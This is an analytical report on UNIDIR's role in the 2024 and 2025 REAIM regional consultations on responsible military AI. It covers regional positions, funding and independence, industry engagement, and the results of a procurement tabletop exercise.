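# UNIDIR's role and reports in the regional consultations on responsible military AI (REAIM)

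## What is UNIDIR, and what did it do in the consultations?

The regional consultations on responsible AI in the military domain were ten meetings, five in 2024 and five in 2025, that governments held to learn how states in different parts of the world see the military use of artificial intelligence. That use includes weapons with autonomous functions, as well as software that analyses intelligence, advises commanders or predicts when a vehicle will need repair. The meetings were part of REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits that the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea began in 2023 outside the United Nations. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a UN research body, sent a researcher to all ten meetings and published a report on each year's meetings. Government press releases about the meetings are short, so most of what outsiders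 know about the discussions comes from those two reports.

According to Digital Watch's profile, *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, founded in 1980, based in Geneva and dependent on voluntary funding. It does research and hosts discussions, but it does not negotiate treaties, and states are free to ignore what it publishes. In its director's report on 2025, UNIDIR (2026) called itself the UN system's dedicated think tank on disarmament and global security, and said it gives impartial advice to states of all sizes. A year earlier, UNIDIR (2025) had also described itself as independent.

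The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. People from governments, companies, universities and civil society in more than 80 countries attended, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024). More than 50 states endorsed its Call to Action, the first of the summits' non-binding outcome documents. The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 and produced a Blueprint for Action. About 2,000 people attended, including delegations from over 90 countries, according to the ministry's *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025). Spain had planned the third summit for September 2025 but held it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Kenya will host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027, according to The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first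 for Africa*.

The consultations helped prepare for these summits. In a June 2024 release redistributed by Publicnow (2024), the Korean foreign ministry said the first round aimed to raise regional understanding of military AI and to gather opinions that Korea would use in preparing for the Seoul summit. The second round served the same purpose for A Coruña, and it also looked back, since states by then had two outcome documents to accept or decline.

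### The ten meetings

The dates below come from UNIDIR's reports on the first and second rounds of consultations, Yasmin Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Government announcements often list one extra day because they count a preparatory day before a 2024 meeting or, it seems, a round table after a 2025 one.

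| Year | Region | Place | Date | Regional co-host or host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Asia | Singapore | 27 February | Singapore |
| 2024 | South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Istanbul | 23 May | Türkiye |
| 2024 | Europe and North America | Online | 30 May | None listed |
| 2024 | Africa | Nairobi | 6 June | Kenya |
| 2024 | Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago | 14 June | Chile and Costa Rica |
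| 2025 | Asia-Pacific | Seoul | 20–21 May | Republic of Korea |
| 2025 | Europe and North America | Geneva and online | 5 June | France |
| 2025 | West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad | 17–18 June | Pakistan |
| 2025 | Africa | Nairobi | 27–28 August | Kenya |
| 2025 | Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online | 8–9 December | Spain, the Republic of Korea and the Netherlands |

The regional groupings changed between the rounds. Pakistan joined the Asian states in Singapore in 2024, then hosted the meeting for West Asia and the Middle East in 2025. The Istanbul grouping, which had stretched from South East Europe to Central Asia, disappeared. Differences between "Asia" in the 2024 report and "Asia-Pacific" in the 2026 report may therefore reflect a different set of participating states rather than a change in any government's position. The second Latin American and Caribbean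 meeting took place outside the region, in New York and online, eight weeks before the summit it was meant to inform. In both rounds, that region's discussion was broader than the others and included law enforcement, border security and organised crime, because these are large parts of the region's security problem.

Attendance can be compared over time most reliably for Africa. All twelve visiting African countries that Mwende named in *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military* (2024) are among the seventeen that Kenya's Ministry of Defence listed in *CS Defence Opens 2025 Africa Regional REAIM Consultations* (2025). Malawi, Sierra Leone, South Sudan and Zambia were new. Seventeen is still fewer than a third of the continent's states. The Korean ministry's list for Santiago has fourteen of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The views that UNIDIR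 attributes to a region therefore come from some of the states that accepted an invitation.

### 2024: a participant that wrote the report

Korea and the Netherlands organised the first round with their regional co-hosts, and other institutions did much of the practical work. In Singapore, the organising partners were the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva mediation organisation, and the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a Singaporean graduate school and think tank. RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024) lists both as co-organisers and does not mention UNIDIR, while South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote only that experts from the United Nations joined the event. The arrangement in Santiago was similar. *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, a later submission to the UN by Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs,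 names the Chilean and Costa Rican foreign ministries as organisers, the Netherlands and Korea as sponsors, and a University of Chile research centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue as supporting institutions.

That centre ran a one-day forecasting exercise before each of the four in-person meetings. Participants worked through specific situations, such as buying an AI surveillance system from abroad, taking military decisions under time pressure in a tense situation, or training police decision-support software on public databases and synthetic data. The next day states set out their national positions. Six questions guided them:

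- What are the region's most important challenges in using military AI responsibly?
- What helps or hinders regional and international cooperation?
- How does the region view the application of international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in armed conflict) to military AI, and what makes applying it hard?
- How are states putting responsible AI into practice, and which good practices can they share?
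- What should international discussions treat as priorities?
- What should happen next in governance?

UNIDIR played a modest role in the consultations. Afina lists it among the organisations that attended, along with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and others, and the Korean release on Santiago also lists UNIDIR among the visiting experts. UNIDIR then wrote the public report. It already had ties to the conveners. In an account of the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR (2026) said it had advised successive host states, the Netherlands, Korea and Spain, since well before 2023.

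### 2025: "knowledge partner"

UNIDIR took a larger role in the second round. Spain joined Korea and the Netherlands as a convener, and Afina writes that UNIDIR facilitated the meetings "in its capacity as knowledge partner". The meetings included plenary and small-group sessions on three themes. States first described their national policies, the opportunities and risks they saw, and what they took the "military domain" to include. They then reviewed the 2023 and 2024 summits and explained why they had or had not endorsed the outcome documents. Finally, they discussed what the A Coruña summit should cover and how REAIM should relate to the discussions developing within the UN.

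At every meeting, UNIDIR also ran a tabletop exercise in which participants worked through a fictional scenario about buying and using military AI. States had recommended such an exercise in the first round. After each of the meetings in Seoul, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, UNIDIR led a one-day round table for the region's companies, academics and civil society groups, which state representatives could sit in on. In Geneva, it instead set aside parts of the day for these non-state participants.

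Outside descriptions of this role vary. The South Korean ministry wrote that UNIDIR "co-organized" the Seoul meeting, but listed the co-hosts as Korea, Spain and the Netherlands. Kenya's Ministry of Defence said the Nairobi event was organised "in collaboration with" UNIDIR. The ministry's *Curtain Comes Down on 2025 Africa Regional REAIM Consultations* (2025) reports that Kenya's Vice Chief of the Defence Forces thanked the institute at the close for its research, expertise and technical support. For Islamabad, CW Pakistan's *Pakistan Hosts REAIM 2025 Consultations on Responsible Military AI Use* (2025) credits UNIDIR's team with a key role in facilitating the consultations, whereas Radio Pakistan's *Foreign Secretary inaugurates regional consultations on responsible AI in military domain* (2025) mentions only the three partner governments. After the summit, UNIDIR itself went further than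 "facilitated" and described its "design and delivery" of the consultations.

"Knowledge partner", UNIDIR's own term, is the nearest thing to a formal title. "Co-organiser" fairly describes its work in Seoul, where the host government used the verb "co-organise", but there is no sign that it was a standing title across the round, and it would be wrong for 2024. Neither these announcements nor UNIDIR's descriptions of its own role use the word "rapporteur". A rapporteur normally reports on behalf of a meeting, with a mandate from those present, whereas UNIDIR published its own account of meetings it had attended and, in 2025, had helped to run.

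### One author and unnamed states

Afina, a researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, attended all ten meetings and drafted both reports. The reports are probably more consistent than if a team of local note-takers had covered the meetings. But their account of several dozen governments' views relies on one person's notes and judgement, although colleagues and outside reviewers commented on the drafts.

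The reports rarely attribute an opinion to a named country. They usually refer to "a number of states", "some participants" or "many states" in a given region. They do name countries when the matter is already public. Afina, for example, lists the eight countries whose national AI strategies came up in 2025, and notes that Argentina hosted a conference of defence ministers. According to the 2024 report, some African states want to prioritise the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, while others think those risks are less relevant to the region. The report does not identify the states on either side or give their numbers.

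Readers can sometimes partly check Afina's account against public speeches. Radio Pakistan reported that Pakistan's Foreign Secretary, Amna Baloch, opened the Islamabad meeting by saying that autonomous weapon capabilities had been used in South Asia for the first time in a nuclear environment and were shortening the time for decisions in crises. This fits Afina's passage on states in West Asia and the Middle East that were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear escalation, so the passage plausibly reflects the view of at least one government. It is unknown how many of the other sixteen states at the meeting agreed.

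The reports do not always make clear which views are the participants' and which are UNIDIR's. Afina is open about mixing them. The 2024 report offers UNIDIR's "main reflections", and the 2026 report combines a summary of participants' views with some of the institute's observations. The first report often groups states and invited experts in one sentence, without distinguishing an academic's opinion from a defence ministry's position. In the executive summary of the second, Afina notes that states had developed new AI strategies and defence frameworks since 2024, and takes this as evidence of the "catalytic effect" of regional dialogue. States reported the new strategies, but the catalytic effect is UNIDIR's favourable judgement of a process it helped to run. Governments might well have written those strategies anyway, given how fast interest in AI was growing.

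Both reports also carry UNIDIR's disclaimer that the views are the sole responsibility of the author and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR, its staff or its sponsors. Such disclaimers are routine in institutional publishing, but this one seems inconsistent with text presented as "UNIDIR's key findings". Afina's acknowledgements in the two reports don't mention sending a draft to the participating states for approval, and neither report has an annex listing who attended, so the reports should not be cited as an agreed record.

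### Who paid

Korea and Spain funded the 2026 report. Both helped convene the meetings it covers, and Spain hosted the summit where UNIDIR launched it. The Netherlands, the third convener, supports UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, as do Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft. France also co-hosted the Geneva meeting. The 2024 report names no dedicated sponsor, but the programme that produced it received money from both organisers, Korea and the Netherlands, and from Czechia, Germany, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Microsoft.

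UNIDIR discloses all of this on the second page of each report, and it has to raise its own funds because it has no guaranteed budget. Its donors come from every UN regional group. But that range is less reassuring for a single study paid for by two interested governments, particularly since part of the study assesses how well their own initiative has worked. Microsoft's position raises a similar question, because a main conclusion of the 2026 report is that states need more structured engagement with industry.

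People outside UNIDIR reviewed both reports, which offers some protection. Netta Goussac, Alexander Blanchard and Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan commented on the first report. Husham Ahmed, Michael Karimian and a reviewer who chose to remain anonymous commented on the second. Afina gives no affiliations for any of them, so readers cannot tell from the reports alone whether a reviewer worked for a sponsor or for a government that took part.

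The content of the 2026 report is better evidence of independence. It has a subsection on the perceived problems of REAIM and its outcome documents, and Afina records in the executive summary that many states would rather deliberate inside the UN than in initiatives outside it. Korea and Spain are unlikely to have funded the work to get these findings. They could still have had a softer influence on emphasis or wording, which no outsider could detect without the notes of the meetings.

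## What do the two reports say about how regions agree and differ?

In both of UNIDIR's reports, states from every region agree that military AI should comply with international law and that people must remain accountable for its use. They disagree about which risks matter most and whether the world needs new rules. Afina argued in 2024 that most of these differences are harmless if states coordinate well. Many are, but both reports also contain disagreements that coordination would not remove.

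### Six convergences and five divergences

In the 2024 report, Afina identifies six points of "nuanced convergence", themes that states in most or all regions thought important but approached differently:

- the opportunities that responsible military AI offers
- compliance with international law and ethics
- the human element, as a way of keeping someone accountable
- engagement with companies, academics and civil society
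- regional dialogue that takes account of local conditions
- capacity-building, such as training and technical education

The five points of divergence are:

- local contexts and realities
- regulatory approaches and legal traditions
- priorities and perceptions of risk
- the availability of resources
- the "desired endgame", meaning what governance should eventually produce

On several points, states agreed on what to discuss but not on what to do. For example, they generally wanted to involve companies but disagreed about whether companies should help make the rules. They all wanted military AI to be "responsible" but had no shared definition of the word.

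International law appears on the lists of both agreements and differences, because nearly every government accepts that it applies but governments interpret it differently. International humanitarian law dominated the discussion in Asia, in Europe and North America, and in the group running from South East Europe to Central Asia, where states mostly asked what it permits and how to show that a system complies with it. Latin American and Caribbean states put more weight on the law's purpose of protecting civilians and limiting the effects of war, and many of them thought AI dehumanises war further. Asian states wanted realistic monitoring and enforcement with the help of technical experts, and they were unsure how AI would affect the law of the sea.

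Agreement on the human element is also limited. States generally thought that some human judgement or control was necessary and that commanders remain responsible for their operations. But some argued that keeping a human in the loop is sometimes neither feasible nor desirable, as in cyber defence, where software may have to react faster than a person can. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* also describes the practical definition of human control as politically contested. Russia, which the REAIM hosts did not invite to their summits, is further from agreement. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations' priority was human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". REAIM's participants may therefore agree more than military powers do as a whole.

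Many of the differences come from geography and the kind of violence a region faces. Asian states were especially interested in AI for maritime security. Communication links are hard to maintain on the high seas, which makes autonomous vessels attractive. These states also wanted strict acceptance tests to check that imported systems work in local waters. From South East Europe to Central Asia, armed forces often fight non-state groups in cluttered or inaccessible terrain, and Türkiye, Iran and China supply many of the drones in use. Costa Rica has no army, so its priority is peaceful uses of AI.

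Differences in resources also affect states' ability to hold each other to account. Small Caribbean states sometimes accept larger states' help in fighting crime. According to Afina, the larger states often use AI in these operations without disclosing much about it, so the host government cannot establish who is responsible if something goes wrong.

### Non-state armed groups

Non-state armed groups came up at all five consultations in 2024. Participants worried that cheap drones and open-source AI would help these groups attack, hack and spread disinformation. Afina uses the issue to show how three regions can share a concern but raise different legal questions about it.

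African states started from human rights, particularly the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Human rights law also covers policing and counter-terrorism in peacetime, and it generally gives individuals more protection than international humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. Article 23(1) of the Charter adds a right to national and international peace and security, which Afina connects to the continent's post-colonial experience. This approach covers military AI's effects on trade and on people's economic and social rights, as well as the legality of particular strikes.

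States in the group running from South East Europe to Central Asia asked how anyone could hold an armed group liable. They had little doubt that humanitarian law applies once the violence is serious enough to count as a non-international armed conflict. Enforcing the law is harder because it takes political will, money and access to the area where the evidence is. AI makes enforcement harder still because investigators may be unable to trace how an opaque system produced an error, and the company that built it may be abroad. These states wanted more research on compensation for civilian victims and on "grey zone" operations, such as cyberattacks that fall between peace and open conflict.

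Latin American and Caribbean states mostly saw armed groups as a problem of organised crime, and so of law enforcement. The central legal question for them is the right to life, which forbids "arbitrary" killing in both war and peace. As an illustration, Afina cites a 2019 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The committee said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless they have established that doing so respects the right to life. Afina does not attribute this view to any delegation.

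The choice of starting point matters in practice. In an armed conflict, soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because they are fighters, while police may intentionally kill someone only when it is strictly necessary to protect life. Software that identifies members of an armed group from phone records and drone footage could therefore help an army find lawful targets in a civil war, but the same output would give police no legal basis for shooting anyone.

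These approaches are compatible, since a government can respect the right to life while working out how to prosecute an armed group. But states that fear such groups can still disagree on policy, even within one region. Some Latin American and Caribbean states worried that new prohibitions would limit what they could do against armed groups that may already be using AI.

### A treaty, a code of conduct or existing law

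Some states at the 2024 consultations wanted a new treaty on military AI. Others preferred to deal first with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A number of states wanted the two discussions to proceed together, and others thought existing international law was sufficient. Afina does not say which regions held these views, but does describe each region's general position on the goal:

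| Region in 2024 | General position | Divisions within the region |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | A regional instrument first, with general international rules above it and detailed national strategies below | None described on this point |
| Asia | None described | Some wanted to prohibit uses with severe humanitarian effects; others wanted to decide case by case |
| South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | A formal framework, such as a treaty or a code of conduct | None described on this point |
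| Europe and North America | None described | Some wanted binding law; others feared overregulation and opposed a treaty |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Regulation of some kind | Brazil, Chile and Mexico stressed legal requirements and technical solutions; Costa Rica stressed a political process and new norms; a third group worried about prohibitions |

The split within Europe and North America looks the hardest to bridge. States that favoured binding law took inspiration from the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier systems but exempts military ones. Their opponents rejected a treaty and any document that might lead to one. States in the Istanbul group saw a code of conduct as a reasonable middle option, but these opponents could resist it if it seemed to be a first step towards binding rules. Afina presents the Latin American blocs as complementary, and some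 states there combined approaches.

A state's region is a poor guide to its views on binding limits. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the 2024 CCW talks. New Zealand, Pakistan and Palestine were among the states that wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from areas with civilians and to let them target only objects, not people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such categorical limits because they thought compliance with the law depends on the context. Austria, Mexico, Pakistan and Palestine also argued that weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace would break humanitarian law, but the United States disagreed.

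Military strength may explain more than region does. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, published in July 2026, describes states with strong militaries and advanced AI as cautious about new law or opposed to it, because they don't want limits on their own use of AI. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army, doesn't fit this pattern well.

### What counts as "military"?

States need some idea of what the military domain includes before they can agree on rules for AI in it. In 2024, some regions considered fighting organised crime an integral part of the domain, while others considered it law enforcement. The 2025 consultations produced more examples. Armed forces in Latin America and the Caribbean build airports and other infrastructure, and some countries' defence institutions protect the environment or prevent illegal fishing. Participants also asked about soldiers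 who use ordinary cloud services and AI office software, and about trade that helps finance military technology.

Some participants suggested borrowing from the International Criminal Court, which looks at what a person or organisation does rather than their formal label. By that test, an army unit on police duty might fall under the rules for policing. Afina leaves the question open and uses the widest possible scope for the 2026 report. That is sensible for a summary of participants' views, but negotiators will need to settle on a definition. A narrow one would leave out the uses that matter most to much of Latin America, while a wide one might bring software such as payroll systems into disarmament talks.

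### What changed in 2025

Afina reports that more governments had or were writing national AI strategies in 2025. Some of the strategies that states mentioned are general but may also apply to the armed forces. One state had set up a unit in its armed forces to check that military AI complies with humanitarian law, and another had a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. South East Asian defence ministers had issued a joint statement on AI cooperation.

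Many African strategies date from 2024 and 2025, and participants credited the first consultations for this. But the African Union's continental AI strategy may explain much of the increase. Many African governments told the 2024 Nairobi meeting that they were waiting for it before finishing their own strategies, and African ministers adopted it eleven days after the meeting.

Other prominent concerns in 2025 were nuclear escalation, which worried states in West Asia and the Middle East, and the spread of AI to armed groups, which many African states concentrated on. The nuclear concern is partly about AI in command systems and partly that a conventional war could turn nuclear if software speeds up an exchange of strikes between nuclear-armed states. Participants in the round tables added that an adversary could secretly corrupt the data in an early-warning system before anyone switched the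 system on.

It is hard to tell how much these worries had grown, because states had already raised both in 2024 and neither report measures how often they came up. The Islamabad meeting also took place only weeks after Pakistan's brief conflict with India, which would have made nuclear escalation a prominent topic there even if opinion elsewhere had not changed.

Lastly, the focus moved from agreeing on principles to applying them. In 2025 states wanted guidance on buying AI systems, investigating incidents and assigning responsibility between governments and suppliers. Afina's first report had already recorded that many wanted to go beyond "norms, principles and political commitments". By 2026 the need to apply principles had become a central conclusion, and Afina's second report says that the question is no longer which principles underpin responsible military AI. That seems too optimistic,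 because the same report describes a dispute over the word "responsible".

### The dispute over "responsible"

At the 2025 consultations, a number of states, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to calling greater lethality an "opportunity". They were generally willing to use AI for logistics, recruitment, humanitarian support, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians. But they argued that making weapons deadlier is the opposite of responsible and does not contribute to international peace, and that international discussions should focus on preventing such uses.

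Other states thought modern warfare makes developing and using military AI a "responsible" imperative, provided they follow international law. Several opportunities that Afina lists support this view. AI can help defend troops and infrastructure against drones and missiles. In principle, it could also help soldiers distinguish civilians from fighters and judge whether the expected civilian harm from an attack would be excessive. A state that refused such tools might therefore protect its own people and foreign civilians less well.

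The two sides are partly arguing about different effects, since a more accurate weapon could kill more enemy fighters and fewer civilians. Participants acknowledged that the legal benefits claimed in the second argument would follow only if the systems were reliable. But better evidence about reliability wouldn't settle the disagreement, because some states object to any international text that encourages lethal force, however accurate. Afina calls this a "fundamental misalignment" and says there is no universally accepted way to reconcile the positions.

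These differences also affect practical work. States can agree on how to test a decision-support system for errors while disagreeing about its purpose. But they will find it harder to agree on what a good result is if some want the system to make attacks more effective and others don't want it to support attacks at all.

### Are the differences harmless?

In the 2024 report, Afina argues that regional differences are "not inherently harmful" to a common international approach and are sometimes necessary. Regions have different security problems, so identical policies would suit some of them badly. The differences will usually not lead to fragmentation if governments understand one another's reasons and coordinate internationally. Many African states proposed a similar approach, with general rules at the international level, more specific ones for the continent and the most detailed ones at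 the national level.

Outside sources support the premise. Soliman (2025), in a policy note published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that military AI governance will be more stable if it includes the perspectives of the Global South and middle powers and accounts for regional security dynamics. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a survey of AI governance in general, also treats regional variation as potentially legitimate, but considers it a problem when it prevents countries from agreeing on a shared minimum of protection.

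That condition is more useful than Afina's, which is too hedged to test easily. The 2024 claim applies "most of the time" and only if coordination is "effective", so anyone could blame a failure on poor coordination. Afina also concedes that differing priorities can cause friction and hinder consensus. By July 2026, Just Security was describing international efforts as overlapping and dispersed, so the coordination the claim depends on did not yet exist.

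Many of the differences between regions don't prevent them from accepting the same basic rules. These include Asia's interest in the sea, Latin America's interest in organised crime, and the three approaches to armed groups. Differences in resources are a bigger obstacle, because a state without engineers or lawyers can't carry out the reviews it has agreed to, even if other states understand its position. Coordination would help such a state only if it brought money and expertise, and some participants in 2025 pointed out that international aid was shrinking.

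The dispute over a treaty is a different kind of disagreement. States that want one could conclude it among themselves, but it would not bind those that stayed out, which would probably include some of the most capable militaries. After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, the states that oppose a treaty already understand the other side's reasons. They oppose it because they have different interests and, in some cases, a different view of what the law already requires.

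Regions differ over how to address nuclear weapons. In 2025 some Latin American and Caribbean states objected to the reference to nuclear weapons in REAIM's 2024 outcome document because they thought such language could legitimise weapons that the region has long campaigned to abolish. Representatives from other regions saw AI and nuclear weapons as an easy topic for starting informal talks. The United States had already faced the same objection to its political declaration on military AI. As Palayer and Bruun recount, it removed the passage on nuclear command and control, and 58 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. The change helped attract more signatories, but the declaration no longer covered a use of AI that some governments consider the most dangerous.

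Participants in both rounds wanted to preserve the benefits of open-source AI and limit its dangers. Free models give poorer countries access to technology they could not otherwise afford, but they give armed groups the same access. Any restriction on releasing these models will therefore give up some of the benefit to reduce the danger. Governments that agree on all the facts may still choose differently, depending on whether they fear armed groups more than permanent dependence on foreign suppliers.

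## How did UNIDIR involve companies and researchers, and what did its voting exercise show?

In 2025 UNIDIR brought companies, academics and civil society groups into the consultations through opening panels, a tabletop exercise and round tables. It concluded that governments need organised contact with industry to put their principles for military AI into practice. In the exercise, participants voted on the conditions they would set when buying three AI systems. Participants in every region gave substantial support to repeated legal checks on software that helps commanders decide whether to use force. Many of the finer regional comparisons are weak, because in some regions perhaps only eight to ten people voted.

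### The case for outside expertise, and the objection to it

Private companies conduct and fund much of the research on AI. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) argue in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that governments therefore need to work with the people who build these systems and with the academics and civil society groups who scrutinise them.

One reason to involve companies and researchers is that someone has to turn legal rules into technical requirements. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, but engineers can't build that rule into target-identification software without deciding what counts as evidence. Afina and Persi Paoli give the example of carrying a weapon, which means different things in different cultures. Software trained on data from one country could misjudge armed civilians in another, a problem that lawyers can point out but developers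 have to fix in the data.

Another reason to involve companies and researchers is that people who build and test AI can tell negotiators whether a proposed safeguard would work. Companies also have something to learn, because some Latin American, Caribbean and Asian states suspected in 2024 that firms knew too little about the law that binds their customers. Afina notes that a developer who supports a war effort might count as taking a direct part in hostilities, and so become a lawful target.

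In 2024, states disagreed, even within the same region, over how much influence companies, academics and civil society should have. Some argued that only states have the sovereign right to make rules, and that outsiders should only help carry them out. Others wanted outside input built into formal negotiations. Several discussed the UN's cybersecurity talks as a model, in which industry representatives can share their expertise but states keep the power to decide.

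The objection is reasonable, particularly when applied to companies, which profit from some rules and lose money from others. But it is about who should make decisions, and UNIDIR is mostly arguing about who should supply information. The cyber model could satisfy both sides if everyone can see what influence the outsiders had.

*The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a later policy note (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025), points out that the UN invites outside submissions but often doesn't show how far they shape the final text. Visas, travel costs and English-only rules also keep out organisations from poorer countries. An open invitation may therefore mostly attract organisations that already have money and staff.

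### RAISE and its six priorities

UNIDIR already had a forum for this work. With Microsoft, it launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. Participants chose six priority areas:

- a shared knowledge base, including a lexicon of how states use words such as "autonomy" and "control"
- trust between states, in the technology and in the people who build and use it
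- the human element, from the design of a system to the training of its operators
- data practices, including bias in training data
- management of a system over its whole life, including its disposal
- destabilisation, such as arms races and the spread of AI to malicious groups

UNIDIR considered the first three to be questions of governance rather than technology, and used them as topics for the 2025 consultations. It widened the first to include capacity-building. RAISE has also contributed to a conference that UNIDIR first held in 2025. The second conference brought together diplomats, companies, academics and military experts, according to UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026).

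UNIDIR's web page *RAISE* describes the forum as neutral, trusted and independent. RAISE includes people from all the UN's regional groups and nationals of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so it has a wider reach than the REAIM summits, which left Russia out. But Microsoft has a commercial interest in how governments buy AI, so it is harder to establish that RAISE is neutral between companies than that it is neutral between states.

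### Three channels in 2025

Selected outside experts spoke on a panel at the start of the consultations, and some then joined state delegations for the tabletop exercise. Outsiders had the most time in the round tables, which covered the three RAISE topics and others that UNIDIR chose to suit each region, such as procurement, nuclear command and the spread of AI to armed groups.

Participants in the round tables complained that no authoritative framework tells companies how to apply international law or the principles of responsible AI. Each company therefore makes its own judgement. Large, diversified technology companies often have some programme for responsible development, but specialised defence companies may not. The timing of contracts adds to the problem, because companies usually negotiate sales of dual-use (civilian and military) technology in peacetime, before anyone has used it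 in an operation.

Buyers also worried that a supplier might sell the same system to an adversary. Participants suggested contract clauses to prevent this, although they thought governments would have to judge each case separately. Some hoped that if enough companies disclosed how they test their systems and comply with the law, customers would come to expect such disclosure and the market would reward it.

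The role of companies and researchers differed by region. In West Asia and the Middle East, participants insisted that states were the main stakeholders, since government agencies do much of the region's research. Participants from Europe and North America described a fast-growing defence AI industry, and some linked its growth to the war in Ukraine. In Latin America and the Caribbean, some governments mainly consulted their defence colleges, and participants thought the region lacked an established community of experts. Asia-Pacific institutions were short of money, and the Pacific Islands were poorly represented.

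### Is industry engagement a "necessary condition"?

Afina concludes from the second round that a structured, neutral and independent channel to industry is increasingly seen as "a necessary condition" for putting the principles of responsible AI into practice. Long before anyone deploys a system, companies make many of the choices that determine whether it is safe and lawful. They select the training data, design the interface and run the early tests. Most of the states consulted expect to buy AI from abroad, so they depend on suppliers for information about the data, design and tests.

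This is a good argument for dealing with industry, but a weaker one for using any particular international channel. A large buyer can demand test data in its contract without attending a forum. Small buyers have less bargaining power and stand to gain more from common guidelines, which Afina and Persi Paoli had already recommended in 2024. A state that builds its systems in government laboratories needs outside companies less.

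The conclusion also suits UNIDIR, which describes RAISE as "neutral" and "independent". Afina does not say how many participants thought such a channel was necessary, but reports that a significant number of states doubted how effective engagement would be and wanted to protect their sovereignty. The 2024 dispute is also unresolved. Companies may be needed to carry out rules but have no right to help write them.

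### The procurement exercise, step by step

UNIDIR designed the tabletop exercise to make participants choose between safeguards that they might all support in principle. They played officials of a state in a fictional, escalating conflict who had two months to buy three systems:

- electronic warfare equipment that uses AI to disrupt an enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals
- a swarm of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that navigate autonomously and track the enemy's smuggling
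- a decision-support system that upgrades existing battle-management software and advises commanders, including on the use of force

The swarm consisted of sea vehicles at the Asia-Pacific meeting and aircraft elsewhere. UNIDIR chose the short deadline to reflect a worldwide trend towards buying AI quickly. Several participants responded that states must still follow the law when they buy quickly.

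Participants first discussed in groups ten assurance measures that UNIDIR had defined. Assurance measures are conditions that a buyer sets to gain confidence in a system. Each person then voted for the three measures they would prioritise for each system, and the groups discussed the results.

Some measures involve trade-offs. Many participants wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance to the buyer, but most of them admitted that their countries lacked the staff to maintain advanced AI. An outside auditor could supply missing expertise and reassure the public, but would also see military secrets. Participants suggested vetting auditors carefully or giving the task to another government body or to parliament.

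Because attendance differed between regions, UNIDIR published percentages instead of vote counts. Each region's votes for a system add up to 100%, so a measure would receive 10% if people spread their votes evenly. If nobody could vote twice for the same measure, the maximum is about 33%. These are Afina's figures for the decision-support system:

| Condition set by the buyer | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
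|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Regular performance reviews | 10.9 | 12.6 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Regular audits by an independent third party | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Full control of maintenance, including retraining | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Full control of decommissioning, including data deletion | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
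| Access to training data, test methods and laboratory history | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Digital forensics, with agreed responsibilities | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Supplier's responsibility for consistent reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities found after the sale | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| A backdoor for the supplier to look for new vulnerabilities | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

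Among the measures with much support, legal reviews had the most even results across regions, with between 16.1% and 18.5% of the votes in each. If everyone cast three votes for three different measures, roughly half of the voters in each region chose legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's member states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. Afina and Persi Paoli argue that one check may not be enough for AI, because a system's behaviour can change over its lifetime.

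Support for outside audits varied far more, from 16.1% in Europe and North America to 1.1% in Asia-Pacific. Giving the supplier a backdoor got very little support in any region, at most 4.5% for any system.

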